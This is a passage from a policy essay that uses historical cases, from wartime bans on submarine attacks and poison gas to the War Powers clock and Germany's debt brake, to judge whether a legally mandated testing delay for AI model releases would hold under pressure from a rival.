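Officials and soldiers can refuse to carry out a decision, so their opinions matter separately from the general public's. The Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst surveyed Americans with military training in June 2025, while Israel and then the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites. The share who thought the president should keep sole authority over nuclear weapons fell by 10 percentage points during the crisis. In this group at least, seeing a president use force did not increase support for giving one person unchecked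 control. However, these survey answers are weak evidence that respondents would disobey an order.

Allies can punish a government faster than voters can. British voters hardly punished Eden over Suez, but the United States threatened to block Britain's access to dollars from the International Monetary Fund while the pound was already in danger, and the British government stopped the operation at once. An ally that feared an untested AI model might also withhold money, intelligence or market access, though an ally that feared the same rival might want the model released.

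### An experiment on an AI release

An opinion poll on whether AI companies should slow down or test more would be a poor guide to how voters would treat a president who broke a release gate, because people can easily favor caution when the question mentions no downside. More than 80 percent of Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents agreed that armies should never target civilians, yet most of Sagan and Valentino's respondents would have approved of doing so when American soldiers' lives were at stake. Support for AI safety could fall in the same way if the alternative were losing to China. People who worry about AI also may not vote on the issue, especially if that means voting against their own party.

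No published experiment appears to have tested whether voters would support waiving an AI safety law to stay ahead of a rival. One would not be hard to design. Every respondent could read that the president had allowed a company to release a model after 20 days of testing. The researchers would randomly vary whether a law required 60 days, whether the president broke that law or used a lawful waiver, and whether a Chinese model was about to appear.

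Suppose that, with no rival in the story, 55 percent disapproved of the release when it broke the law and 45 percent disapproved when no law existed. The law would then add 10 points of disapproval. If adding the Chinese model cut those figures to 40 and 39 percent, the law would add only 1 point in the situation where the country most needed it to work. The answers about the lawful waiver would show whether voters treat it as a breach. If they did, a president would keep little more support by using the waiver than by breaking the law.

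## Historical cases where the law allowed no waiver

Governments under real threat have faced legal rules that allowed no waiver. Their conduct is better evidence than survey answers about an imaginary war, because respondents lose nothing if that war goes badly. Five such rules cover merchant shipping, poison gas, torture, landmines and amendments to Ukraine's constitution. All five are explicit, unlike the law on nuclear weapons in the 1996 opinion. They are not a representative sample. The best-documented rules are usually ones that somebody fought over, so the share of these five that failed doesn't show how often such rules fail.

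### Sinking merchant ships without warning

Submarines rely on hiding, but the law of the 1930s required them to reveal themselves before sinking a merchant ship. Under Article 22 of the *London Treaty on Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armaments* (1930), a submarine first had to put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather allowed and land or another ship was close by. The only exceptions were for ships that persistently refused to stop or that resisted a search. The article had no end date, so it remained in force when the rest of the treaty expired in 1936. The *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare* (1936) repeated the article so that other countries could accept it, and eventually had 53 parties.

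German submariners began the Second World War under orders to obey the rule. Hitler hoped to avoid a conflict with Britain and the United States, according to *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994). But on September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the British passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Britain treated the sinking as deliberate and took countermeasures, some of which broke the spirit of the rule. German submariners cited those measures when they asked for the restrictions on them to be lifted.

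That month a German naval staff officer proposed a way to hide breaches. Commanders would have unspoken approval to sink darkened ships in areas where only British vessels sailed, provided they wrote in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Two German admirals later denied that the navy had issued such an order, though a biographer of the submarine commander Karl Dönitz says it was official policy. By October Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction. It extended the attacks to other countries' ships area by area, according to the Nuremberg judgment, which the French history site PHDN reproduces. In January 1940, for example, new orders covered Greek ships around Britain and then all ships in part of the North Sea.

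The United States dropped the rule about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. At 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on December 7, 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, sent an order quoted in HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*: "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare."

Stark could act so quickly because the Navy had prepared. The Naval War College and experienced submarine officers had argued for unrestricted warfare before the attack (Doughty, 2016). According to *Execute Against Japan*, Wisecup's (2010) review of Joel Ira Holwitt's history of the decision, the Navy's General Board rejected a March 1941 memo recommending it, but Stark kept it anyway. He knew that the State Department would never consent, so he did not ask before the war, but he let the American commander in the Philippines know what to expect. No known document shows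 that civilian leaders took part in the decision.

The order was therefore an open breach, which officers had prepared by keeping the question away from the people most likely to refuse. The United States also committed this breach without facing an existential threat. Japan had badly damaged the Pacific Fleet but was not about to conquer the country, and the planning began before the attack.

The treaty did affect the Navy in peacetime. Many American officers believed that if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning, other navies would hunt them down as pirates. They trained to fight fast, armored warships instead, and the Navy entered the war with very few tactics for attacking trade. Although the rule did not delay the decision to attack merchant ships without warning, it delayed the Navy's ability to do so.

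Nobody faced legal consequences for the American breach. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Dönitz had violated the rule but did not base his sentence on that violation. In PHDN's text of the judgment, the judges cite a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific.

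### Poison gas in the same war

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas in war and makes no exception for emergencies. Britain, France and others reserved the right to reply in kind, so in effect they promised only not to use it first. Britain and Germany exchanged such pledges at the start of the Second World War. Both had gas ready, and the head of German chemical warfare thought gas favored whoever attacked first.

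Legro describes several incidents that either side could have used as an excuse to use gas. In September 1939 Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge near Jasło and killed German soldiers. German commanders chose to assume that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 German units sent five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and 12 soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but their leaders judged the evidence too weak to act on.

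The Allies were just as careful. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The gas contributed to the deaths of many civilians and soldiers. The Allies censored the news, and when they could no longer keep it secret, they prepared a statement that they would not use gas unless the enemy did first.

The German state faced extinction in early 1945, so this wartime case comes closest to a true test of survival. German forces still did not use gas. They devoted scarce transport to moving their stocks away from the advancing armies so that the Allies would have no pretext to use their own gas. Legro cites another historian's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end and that officers did not carry out the order. If so, the officers who could refuse mattered more than Hitler's view of the law.

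### Retaliation, military culture and law

Because both limits applied to the same countries in the same war, the stakes alone cannot explain why one failed and the other held. Legro argues in *Cooperation under Fire* that a military keeps a limit when the forbidden method does not fit its idea of how to fight. The German army wanted speed, and heavy gas munitions would have clogged its supply lines. British officers disliked gas because it had brought civilian chemists into their work and complicated the battlefield. Submarine attacks on trade, by contrast, were central to how Germany's submarine crews expected to win.

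The theory also fits the bombing of cities, which no treaty covered but which Britain and Germany had agreed to avoid. When British bombers attacked German territory in May 1940, Germany did not respond in kind, because its air force existed mainly to support the army. In August, 12 German bombers missed their targets and hit London. Britain, whose air force had believed in strategic bombing for 20 years, then sent about 100 bombers to Berlin.

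Military culture explains the Pacific case poorly. Legro notes that the American navy had ignored the submarine between the wars despite its potential value against Japan. That culture should have made the United States slow to use submarines against trade, but it did so on the first day of the war. The simpler explanation is that submarines were useful, because Japan was very vulnerable to attacks on its shipping.

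Fear of retaliation explains more of the record on gas, including where the ban failed. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, after ratifying the protocol, and Japan used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. The Nazi government, which held back from using gas on the battlefield, murdered millions of people in gas chambers. But fear of retaliation does not explain everything. British chiefs of staff avoided responding to Japanese gas attacks in 1942 because they feared for India, yet in 1944, when India was no longer at risk, they still refused to accept the evidence.

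The evidence that law restrained leaders is weaker. In June 1940, when a German invasion seemed close, British commanders proposed using gas on the landing beaches even if Germany had not used it first, and Winston Churchill supported the idea. In July 1944 he asked the chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded calculation of whether using gas would help Britain, and called it absurd to consider morality. The chiefs did not want to give up bomber loads of explosives and incendiaries to carry gas. Britain may have kept to the ban partly because Germany never invaded.

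Law had a clearer effect on people of lower rank. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen*, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the treaty required. A German aircraft then drove the submarine off. The captain reported that he had no special instructions about the *Bremen* and considered himself "bound by international law". Legro credits British naval culture, but the captain also said that the navy had specifically stressed the law to its commanders at the start of the war. Because their training included the law, the effects of the two are hard to separate here.

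The law also gave both sides a clear rule, since any use of gas was a breach. That made retaliation a more credible threat, which fits the ban's good record in Morrow's data.

### The torture ban

The Convention against Torture (1984), like the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, bans torture even in emergencies. Under Article 2(2), "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war and public emergency, can justify it. But Article 1 defines torture as severe pain or suffering that officials inflict on purpose or allow others to inflict, and "severe" is a matter of degree.

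After the September 11 attacks, American officials feared a second wave. In March 2002 the United States captured Abu Zubaydah, whom officials believed to be a senior al-Qaeda leader, and the CIA wanted to use harsh methods to make him talk. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on what the law allows, responded on August 1, 2002, with a secret memo signed by its head, Jay Bybee. The memo concluded that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or death. It also argued that Congress could not limit interrogations that the president ordered as commander in chief.

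A second memo of the same date approved ten techniques, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. CIA officers used it on Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that month.

The ban still had some force, because the CIA wanted written legal approval before it used the harshest techniques, and seeking that approval delayed them by weeks. Once officials had the memo, they had little reason left to refuse. Dragu and Polborn argue that clear law can help officials refuse an order together. A secret opinion that calls the order lawful makes joint refusal harder.

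The first memo leaked in June 2004, soon after photographs of abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq became public. The office's new head, Jack Goldsmith, who later co-wrote *Law for States*, withdrew it. Publicity had ended the redefinition, but only after almost two years. In 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of detainees, and in 2009 President Barack Obama ordered the CIA to keep to the army's interrogation manual. Those responsible for the redefinition faced few consequences. The government never prosecuted anyone for using methods that the lawyers had approved, and Bybee had become a federal judge in 2003.

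From 1987, guidelines allowed Israel's security service to use "moderate" physical pressure on suspects to prevent bombings. In September 1999 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the service had no legal authority to use methods such as violent shaking or painful positions. Aharon Barak, the court's president, accepted that the ruling would make it harder to fight terrorism and wrote that a democracy must often fight with one hand tied behind its back.

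The court left a gap in the ban, because an interrogator who used force against someone believed to know about an imminent attack might still avoid conviction by pleading necessity. In theory the ban still holds, since the interrogator acts without permission and risks a trial. But within weeks the attorney general issued guidance on when prosecutors might decline to charge, and interrogators went on using what officials call "special means" in some cases. In 2017 and 2018 the Supreme Court declined to order criminal proceedings in two such cases.

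Human rights groups say the abuse became less routine after the ruling but did not stop. It appears to have grown much worse after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In November 2025, the UN Committee against Torture said it was deeply concerned about reports of a de facto state policy of organized and widespread torture. Judges were supposed to weigh the defense after the fact, but it had come to work much like a waiver that the government granted in advance and did not have to publish.

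### Leaving the landmine treaty

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans antipersonnel landmines "under any circumstances". Members can withdraw, and withdrawal normally takes effect six months after a country gives notice. But if the country is in an armed conflict when the six months are up, "the withdrawal shall not take effect before the end of the armed conflict", according to the clause as quoted in The Express Tribune.

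Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, withdrew lawfully. They gave notice in the summer of 2025, while they were at peace, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The rule that a withdrawal cannot take effect during a war may have encouraged them to hurry. A country that expects an invasion has to give notice at least six months before it starts, so waiting for clearer evidence of danger could mean waiting too long.

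Ukraine had already missed that chance. Russia never joined the convention and had used mines widely since 2014. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports the ministry's argument that this gave the aggressor an advantage and restricted Ukraine's right to self-defense. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a withdrawal decree on June 29, 2025, and acknowledged that leaving in wartime was complicated. Fedir Venislavskyi, a member of parliament's security committee, told reporters that the six-month withdrawal period would pause until the war ended, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention involves key procedural hurdles for Ukraine* (2025).

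Parliament then voted to suspend the convention instead of withdrawing from it. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Parliament Approves Suspension of Ottawa Treaty* reports that 299 members supported the law, which applies until Russia's aggression fully ends. The government introduced, passed and signed it within days and without public consultation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Ukraine notified the convention's other members through the UN that the suspension ran from July 17, as the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025) records.

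The Ottawa Convention has no suspension clause, so to suspend it Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a country suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that nobody could have foreseen Russia's invasion when Ukraine joined. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argues that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict. A simpler objection is that the convention postpones withdrawal until a war is over, so the countries that negotiated it plainly foresaw that members might be at war.

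The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) also finds the legal case weak but explains the motive as reciprocity, in that Ukraine did not want to obey a limit that its enemy ignored. A country would be in a similar position if its AI developers had to wait for tests and a rival's did not.

Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the other members, meeting in Geneva in December 2025, concluded that the Ottawa Convention does not permit suspension. They could only object, and no court action or penalty followed. According to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), Ukraine was the first country to refuse its obligations under the treaty during an ongoing war.

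Still, the ban had some effect. Ukraine did not suspend the treaty until more than three years after the full-scale invasion, though it did not obey it completely in that time. In November 2024, for example, the United States agreed to supply it with antipersonnel mines, which members may not acquire. When Ukraine did set the treaty aside, it did so by public vote and with formal notice, almost as if the convention had a waiver clause.

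### Ukraine's constitution under martial law

Article 157 of Ukraine's constitution forbids any amendment under martial law or a state of emergency. It also forbids, at all times, amendments that would end the country's independence or violate its territorial integrity. Ukraine has been under martial law since Russia's full-scale invasion of February 24, 2022, so the first ban has applied during a war for the country's survival. As of the end of 2025, parliament had not amended the constitution since the invasion.

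That is compliance in an existential conflict, but the leaders may have sacrificed little by complying. The amendments Russia wanted would have ceded land or dropped the goal of joining NATO, which parliament wrote into the constitution in 2019. Most Ukrainians opposed ceding land anyway, so their leaders' compliance is as weak a test of the law as that of countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without wanting the bomb.

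The government can also get around the article by letting martial law lapse, amending the constitution and declaring martial law again. Martial law continues only if the president proposes and parliament approves each extension, usually for 90 days. But it is the legal basis for many wartime restrictions, including the rule that keeps most men of military age from leaving the country. Ending it in the middle of a war would be dangerous, and that danger protects the article more than its wording does.

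A limit like this can help a leader bargain. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain strength by binding themselves, because the other side must then settle for what the bound negotiators can still give. Davyd Arakhamia, who led Ukraine's delegation in the 2022 peace talks, said in 2023 that Ukraine could not simply have promised neutrality, since its path to NATO was in the constitution. He also said Ukraine did not trust Russia to keep its word, so the law was not the only obstacle. When US President Donald Trump spoke of swapping territory in August 2025, Zelensky replied that the constitution had already settled the question.

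The tactic had limited success. Trump complained that Zelensky had approval to fight a war but needed approval for a land swap. An American peace plan that November still called for Ukraine to write into its constitution that it would not join NATO. By December Zelensky was offering to drop the NATO bid in return for Western security guarantees. He could negotiate over this constitutional goal despite Article 157, but the article barred any formal change until martial law ended.

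An opponent can also use a state's constitution against it. Ukraine did not hold the presidential election due in 2024 because a separate statute bars elections under martial law, and Vladimir Putin has used the delay to question whether Zelensky can legally sign a peace agreement. Russia's constitution has banned giving up territory since 2020, and Russia amended it in 2022 to include four Ukrainian regions that its forces only partly held. When both sides say that their constitutions forbid a concession, neither gains much from being bound, and a settlement becomes harder to reach.

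### What distinguished the rules that held

| Rule | What the threatened state did | Who could make a breach costly |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant ships | The United States broke it openly after secret preparation | Hardly anyone, since other navies had already broken it |
| Poison gas | Britain and Germany kept it against each other | The enemy, within days |
| Torture (US) | The executive redefined it in secret | Congress, courts and voters, once they knew |
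| Torture (Israel) | The court enforced it, then exceptions grew | Judges and prosecutors, who rarely acted |
| Landmines (Russia's neighbors) | Five countries left lawfully in peacetime | Nobody, because they broke no rule |
| Landmines (Ukraine) | Parliament suspended it in public | Other members, but only by criticism |
| Article 157 | Ukraine complied through 2025 | Ukraine's own parliament, courts and voters |

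The rules that held were not worded more strictly than the ones that failed. The rule on merchant ships was at least as strict as the ban on gas, which allowed retaliation, and the torture ban was the strictest of all. The two rules that held best, on gas and on constitutional amendments, forbade things that leaders had limited use for. Breaking the gas ban would also have quickly brought gas attacks from the enemy, and breaking the rule on amendments would have quickly led to the loss of wartime powers or a domestic fight. The theory of self-enforcing rules predicts that rules will hold under these conditions, but seven episodes from five rules cannot confirm it.

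The wording of a ban seems to matter more for how leaders escape it. Because the torture ban covered "severe" pain, lawyers could redefine torture, and they did so in secret. Nobody could plausibly redefine a landmine, so Ukraine's parliament had to vote in public to set the landmine ban aside. Lawyers could similarly redefine terms in a release gate, such as "deployment", and a president with no lawful waiver would have a strong reason to have them do so.

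## Historical cases where waivers were slow or public

A president who has a lawful way around a rule has less reason to redefine its terms, but only if the lawful way is easier than redefining them. Under the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorized hostilities, it has not been easier.

### The 60-day clock on wars

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over President Richard Nixon's veto. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" or a situation where fighting is imminent must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then stop within 60 days unless Congress has authorized the operation (Anderson 2026, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*). The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. The limit applies automatically, without a vote.

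The War Powers clock starts after the president acts, whereas a release gate makes the president wait first. Acting first makes sense in war because a president may have to repel an attack before Congress can meet. A clock that started only after release would make little sense for model weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published.

The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". A House committee report from the time said the word included confrontations in which no shots had been fired. But in 1975 the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that it meant forces actively exchanging fire, according to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026). Congress had put its broad definition in a report instead of the law, and later presidents preferred the narrow one. To get past the resolution's deadline, they have mainly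 argued either that the operation does not amount to hostilities or that the hostilities ended and the clock stopped.

| Conflict | Why the administration thought it could continue |
|---|---|
| Clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf, 1987–88 (Reagan) | Each clash was a separate event |
| Libya, 2011 (Obama) | The bombing did not amount to hostilities |
| Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria, 2023–24 (Biden) | Each round of strikes was a separate event |
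| Boats allegedly carrying drugs, 2025 (Trump) | The boats' crews could not endanger Americans |
| Iran, 2026 (Trump) | A ceasefire had ended the hostilities |

President Barack Obama joined NATO's bombing of Libya in March 2011, and the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out in May. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which had written the torture memos under the previous president, thought the limit applied. Obama sided with other government lawyers, who argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities because the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, escalation was unlikely and the air strikes were modest. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by a member of Obama's party, approved a text stating that the strikes were hostilities, but the bombing continued until October.

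The Trump administration made a similar argument in November 2025, when its strikes on alleged drug boats reached the 60-day mark. An official told the Washington Post that the law was about putting American troops in danger, and that drones carried out most of the strikes from too far away for the boats' crews to hit back. The administration had reported the same kind of strike to Congress in September, and Just Security points out that it could only have done so because it considered the strike hostilities. Under the November reasoning, a president could fight an entire war with drones without triggering the 60-day limit.

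Few operations last long enough to reach the 60-day limit. *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (Finucane and Bridgeman, 2026) cites a review of the unclassified reports that presidents have filed under the resolution. Nearly 40 concerned hostilities that the president described as defensive or as a rescue, and 30 of those operations were over within two days. Counting how often presidents stayed within 60 days would therefore make the limit look much stronger than it is.

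### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. President Trump reported the attack on March 2, which made May 1 the deadline. That day he wrote to Congress that a ceasefire had begun on April 7, that the two sides had not exchanged fire since, and that the hostilities had therefore "terminated". But the US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13, and on April 19 it had fired on and seized an Iranian ship. Trump did not use the 30-day extension, which would have committed him to withdrawing.

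Fighting resumed on July 7. Trump notified Congress in a letter dated July 10, which the administration treated as opening a new 60-day window, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026). That window closed in early September, and the United States was still at war in late November.

Congress tried to stop the war in Iran by vote. The War Powers Resolution originally let Congress order a withdrawal through a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president cannot veto. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure and presenting it to the president to sign or veto. *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) explains that most lawyers think this ruling makes the withdrawal power unconstitutional.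 To force a president to withdraw, Congress therefore has to pass a joint resolution and, if the president vetoes it, override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The House passed a concurrent resolution on June 3 by 215 votes to 208, short of the 282 needed for two-thirds of those voting. The Senate adopted it on June 23, making it the first such measure on Iran to pass both chambers, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). The administration called the effort "poorly timed and meaningless" and changed nothing. Later attempts failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50 in September and by 48 to 51 in November.

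The deadline influenced a few legislators. Susan Collins, a Republican senator, cited the missed deadline when she switched to supporting withdrawal. Thom Tillis, another Republican, gave the administration 60 days from July 10 to convince him that the war was on track. According to ABC News' *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism* (2026), he told reporters that the administration first contacted him only the week before the September vote. He voted for withdrawal. The deadline acted as the kind of shared signal that Weingast's theory predicts, although it moved very few people. A private briefing could also undo its effect. Senator Bill Cassidy supported the June resolution but went back to opposing such measures after administration officials briefed him.

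Anderson argues that the 60-day clock still works as a soft constraint. Trump had called the requirement to seek approval after 60 days "totally unconstitutional", but in his letter he claimed to have met it. When the Navy began protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz in May, officials described the mission as separate, defensive and temporary, all of which would help the administration's case under the resolution. Anderson thinks the administration was trying to avoid a lawsuit and keep the goodwill of legislators whose votes it needed for funding. That may explain its wording, but there is little sign that the law shortened the war.

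Courts have dismissed past suits over the 60-day limit without deciding whether the president had broken it, often because judges thought the dispute belonged to Congress and the president or that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury of their own. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that the advocacy group NIAC Action asked a court on September 24, almost seven months into the war, to declare the war unconstitutional.

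Voters did punish the president's party, which lost both houses of Congress in November. But the war was expensive and had raised fuel prices, so the result is weak evidence that voters cared about the missed deadline. Anderson (2026) writes in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that the Democrats will still lack the votes to override a veto. They will have to attach limits on the war to legislation that Trump needs.

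Iran could not have conquered the United States, so the president had less reason to ignore the clock than he would in an existential rivalry, yet he still got around it twice. The clock is weak because the president decides whether it is running. Finucane and Bridgeman favor bills that would define "hostilities", shorten the limit to 20 days and automatically cut off money for operations that exceed it. Another statute makes it illegal for officials to spend money that Congress has not provided, so the cut-off would give the officials who pay for a war a personal reason to refuse. A president could not remove that reason just by writing a letter to Congress.

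### Germany's debt brake

Since 2009 Germany's constitution has limited the federal government's borrowing to 0.35 percent of GDP a year, after adjusting for the state of the economy. This limit, called the debt brake, has an escape clause. In a natural disaster or an emergency beyond the state's control, a majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can allow more borrowing if they also adopt a plan to repay it. The Bundestag used the clause in 2020, 2021 and 2022, mainly because of the pandemic.

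In early 2022, a new government took €60 billion of unused permission to borrow for the pandemic and moved it into a climate fund. Members of parliament from the opposition Christian Democrats sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer on November 15, 2023. The judges held that the government had not adequately explained how the spending would help overcome the pandemic, and that it could not declare an emergency for one year and borrow the money in later years.

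The ruling forced the government to rewrite its budget and declare another emergency for 2023, and its three parties quarreled over borrowing until the coalition collapsed in November 2024. The rule was easier to enforce because it was expressed in euros and years, which made the breach clear, and because the constitution let a quarter of the Bundestag's members take the case to court. Few members of Congress can bring such a case over a war. Still, the court took almost two years to rule, and the dispute was over a climate fund, which did not make ministers fear for the country's survival.

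Defense was a harder test of Germany's debt brake. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a two-thirds majority amended the constitution to allow a special €100 billion fund for the armed forces. By early 2025 much of that money was committed, and German leaders had begun to doubt that the United States would defend Europe. Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democratic leader, had just won an election after defending the debt brake, but on March 4 he and the Social Democrats proposed exempting defense spending above 1 percent of GDP from it.

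Parties that opposed the plan had won more than a third of the seats in the new Bundestag, enough to block it, so Merz hurried to put it to the outgoing one. The constitutional court declined to stop the vote. Merz needed the support of the Greens, whose conditions included money for the climate and a wider exemption that also covered civil defense, the intelligence services and aid to countries under attack. On March 18 more than 510 members voted for the amendment, which needed 489. The states' chamber approved it three days later.

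When Germany felt threatened, its leaders changed the debt brake openly, through the procedure that the constitution prescribes, and made concessions to another party in exchange for its votes. They did not break the rule or reclassify defense spending as something else. The brake had probably also held back borrowing for the armed forces for years, which its critics consider a serious fault. It therefore bound leaders in two of the three senses of "bind", because they did what it forbade later than they otherwise would have, and did it openly.

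The exit did not work entirely as designed, though. An emergency suspension lasts a year and comes with a repayment plan, while the defense exemption has no end date or repayment requirement, which makes it closer to a partial repeal than a waiver. The outgoing parliament also adopted the exemption after voters had already elected a new one.

The amendment passed both chambers 17 days after Merz announced it, so the exit wasn't slow either. A two-thirds rule delays a decision only while the parties disagree, and a shared fear can end that disagreement quickly. A release gate that relied on such a vote for delay could be removed before a 60-day test was a third complete. Drafters who want a minimum delay have to specify a number of days.

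### Emergencies that renew every year

Other laws rely on publicity instead of delay. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American president can declare an emergency at any time and so gain powers contained in more than a hundred other statutes. The declaration must be public and name the powers the president will use. It lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing it. Every six months, each chamber of Congress is supposed to consider voting on whether to end it.

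Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution. After *Chadha*, it changed the law in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019, both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of overriding him. Congress has ended only one emergency by resolution, the one for Covid-19 in 2023, and President Joe Biden signed that resolution a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

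About 50 national emergencies are in force. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it. Most of the others support sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals, which few Americans object to. The annual renewal notice is typically a few paragraphs long and attracts almost no attention. For about four decades Congress held none of the six-monthly votes.

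In 2025 Trump used this system much more controversially, to impose tariffs on most of the world. He declared emergencies over drug smuggling and the trade deficit, then invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents "regulate" imports during an emergency. The Senate voted several times to end the emergencies behind some of these tariffs. In the House, Republican leaders avoided a vote by passing a rule that the remaining days of the session did not count as calendar days, so the deadline for a vote never arrived.

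The Supreme Court stopped the tariffs on February 20, 2026, when it ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 law does not authorize tariffs. Trump had called the case a matter of life or death for the country. He attacked the decision but obeyed it, and the same day he announced a new worldwide tariff under a different law, which limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

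Publicity contributed to this result indirectly. Because the president had to name the power he was using, importers knew which law to challenge, and each had a customs bill to prove its injury. No voter or legislator had to act. However, the ruling came a year after the first tariffs, and the Court neither decided whether the trade deficit was an emergency nor ended any of the emergencies. A judge reviewing an AI waiver might likewise check whether the statute allowed it but accept the president's word that a rival was about to overtake the country.

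### Clean air exemptions by email

The Clean Air Act contains a waiver much like one a release gate might have. A president can exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollution for up to two years, and can renew the exemption. The president must first find that the technology needed to comply is not available and that the exemption serves national security, and must report each exemption to Congress. No president used this power before 2025.

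In March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency set up an email address and invited companies to request exemptions. Trump granted the first in April, to dozens of coal-fired power plants. Chemical factories, plants that sterilize medical equipment and iron ore processors followed in July, and coke ovens in November. By the end of the year he had exempted more than 150 facilities.

The findings were doubtful. When the agency tightened the limits for coal plants in 2024, it had concluded that most plants already met them, so the technology existed. The proclamations covered whole groups of plants in a few paragraphs and named the plants in an annex. In June 2025 the agency proposed to repeal the tighter limits for coal, so the waiver excused those plants from the limits while the agency worked to abolish them.

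The exemptions were public, as the law required. The press reported them and environmental groups sued, but it is hard to identify a politician who suffered politically for them. The companies that benefited knew what they had gained, while many people living near the plants probably never heard about the exemptions. A cancer that an exemption causes may also appear decades later, and no one will be able to trace it to a proclamation.

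This record is discouraging for a waiver meant to be difficult and public. The two required findings were supposed to limit exemptions to rare cases, but the president makes both, and nobody has to confirm them first. The power went unused for 35 years, which could easily have been mistaken for proof that its conditions were strict. The only change in 2025 was that a president wanted to use it.

### The override that nobody has used

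The British government can overrule its central bank in public. The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the bank set interest rates without political direction, but section 19 allows the Treasury to take over by order if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The Treasury must first consult the bank's governor and then put the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it, and after three months even if they do.

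No government has used the power, despite the financial crisis of 2008, the pandemic and the inflation of 2022. The Canadian and Australian governments have similar powers over their central banks and have never used them either.

The most likely reason is how investors would react. A government that overrules its central bank usually wants cheaper borrowing. But investors who see a minister take control of interest rates will expect higher inflation and demand a higher return to lend to the government. The override could therefore raise the government's borrowing costs within hours.

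In September 2022, Prime Minister Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and the interest rate on long-term British government debt rose by more than a percentage point within days. Truss dismissed her finance minister three weeks after the announcement and resigned the following week. Her government had not used section 19, but any later minister considering it knows how fast investors can react and that Truss lost office soon afterward.

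The fact that a power has not been used is weak evidence, as the Clean Air Act exemptions illustrate. The Treasury may never have needed to overrule the Bank of England, because the Treasury sets the inflation target and chooses the governor, and the bank cut rates sharply in 2008 and 2020, when ministers wanted it to. None of these crises put Britain's survival at stake. A government fighting a major war would probably care less about inflation, and it could also stop investors from moving their money abroad.

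### Ukraine's nine-day reversal

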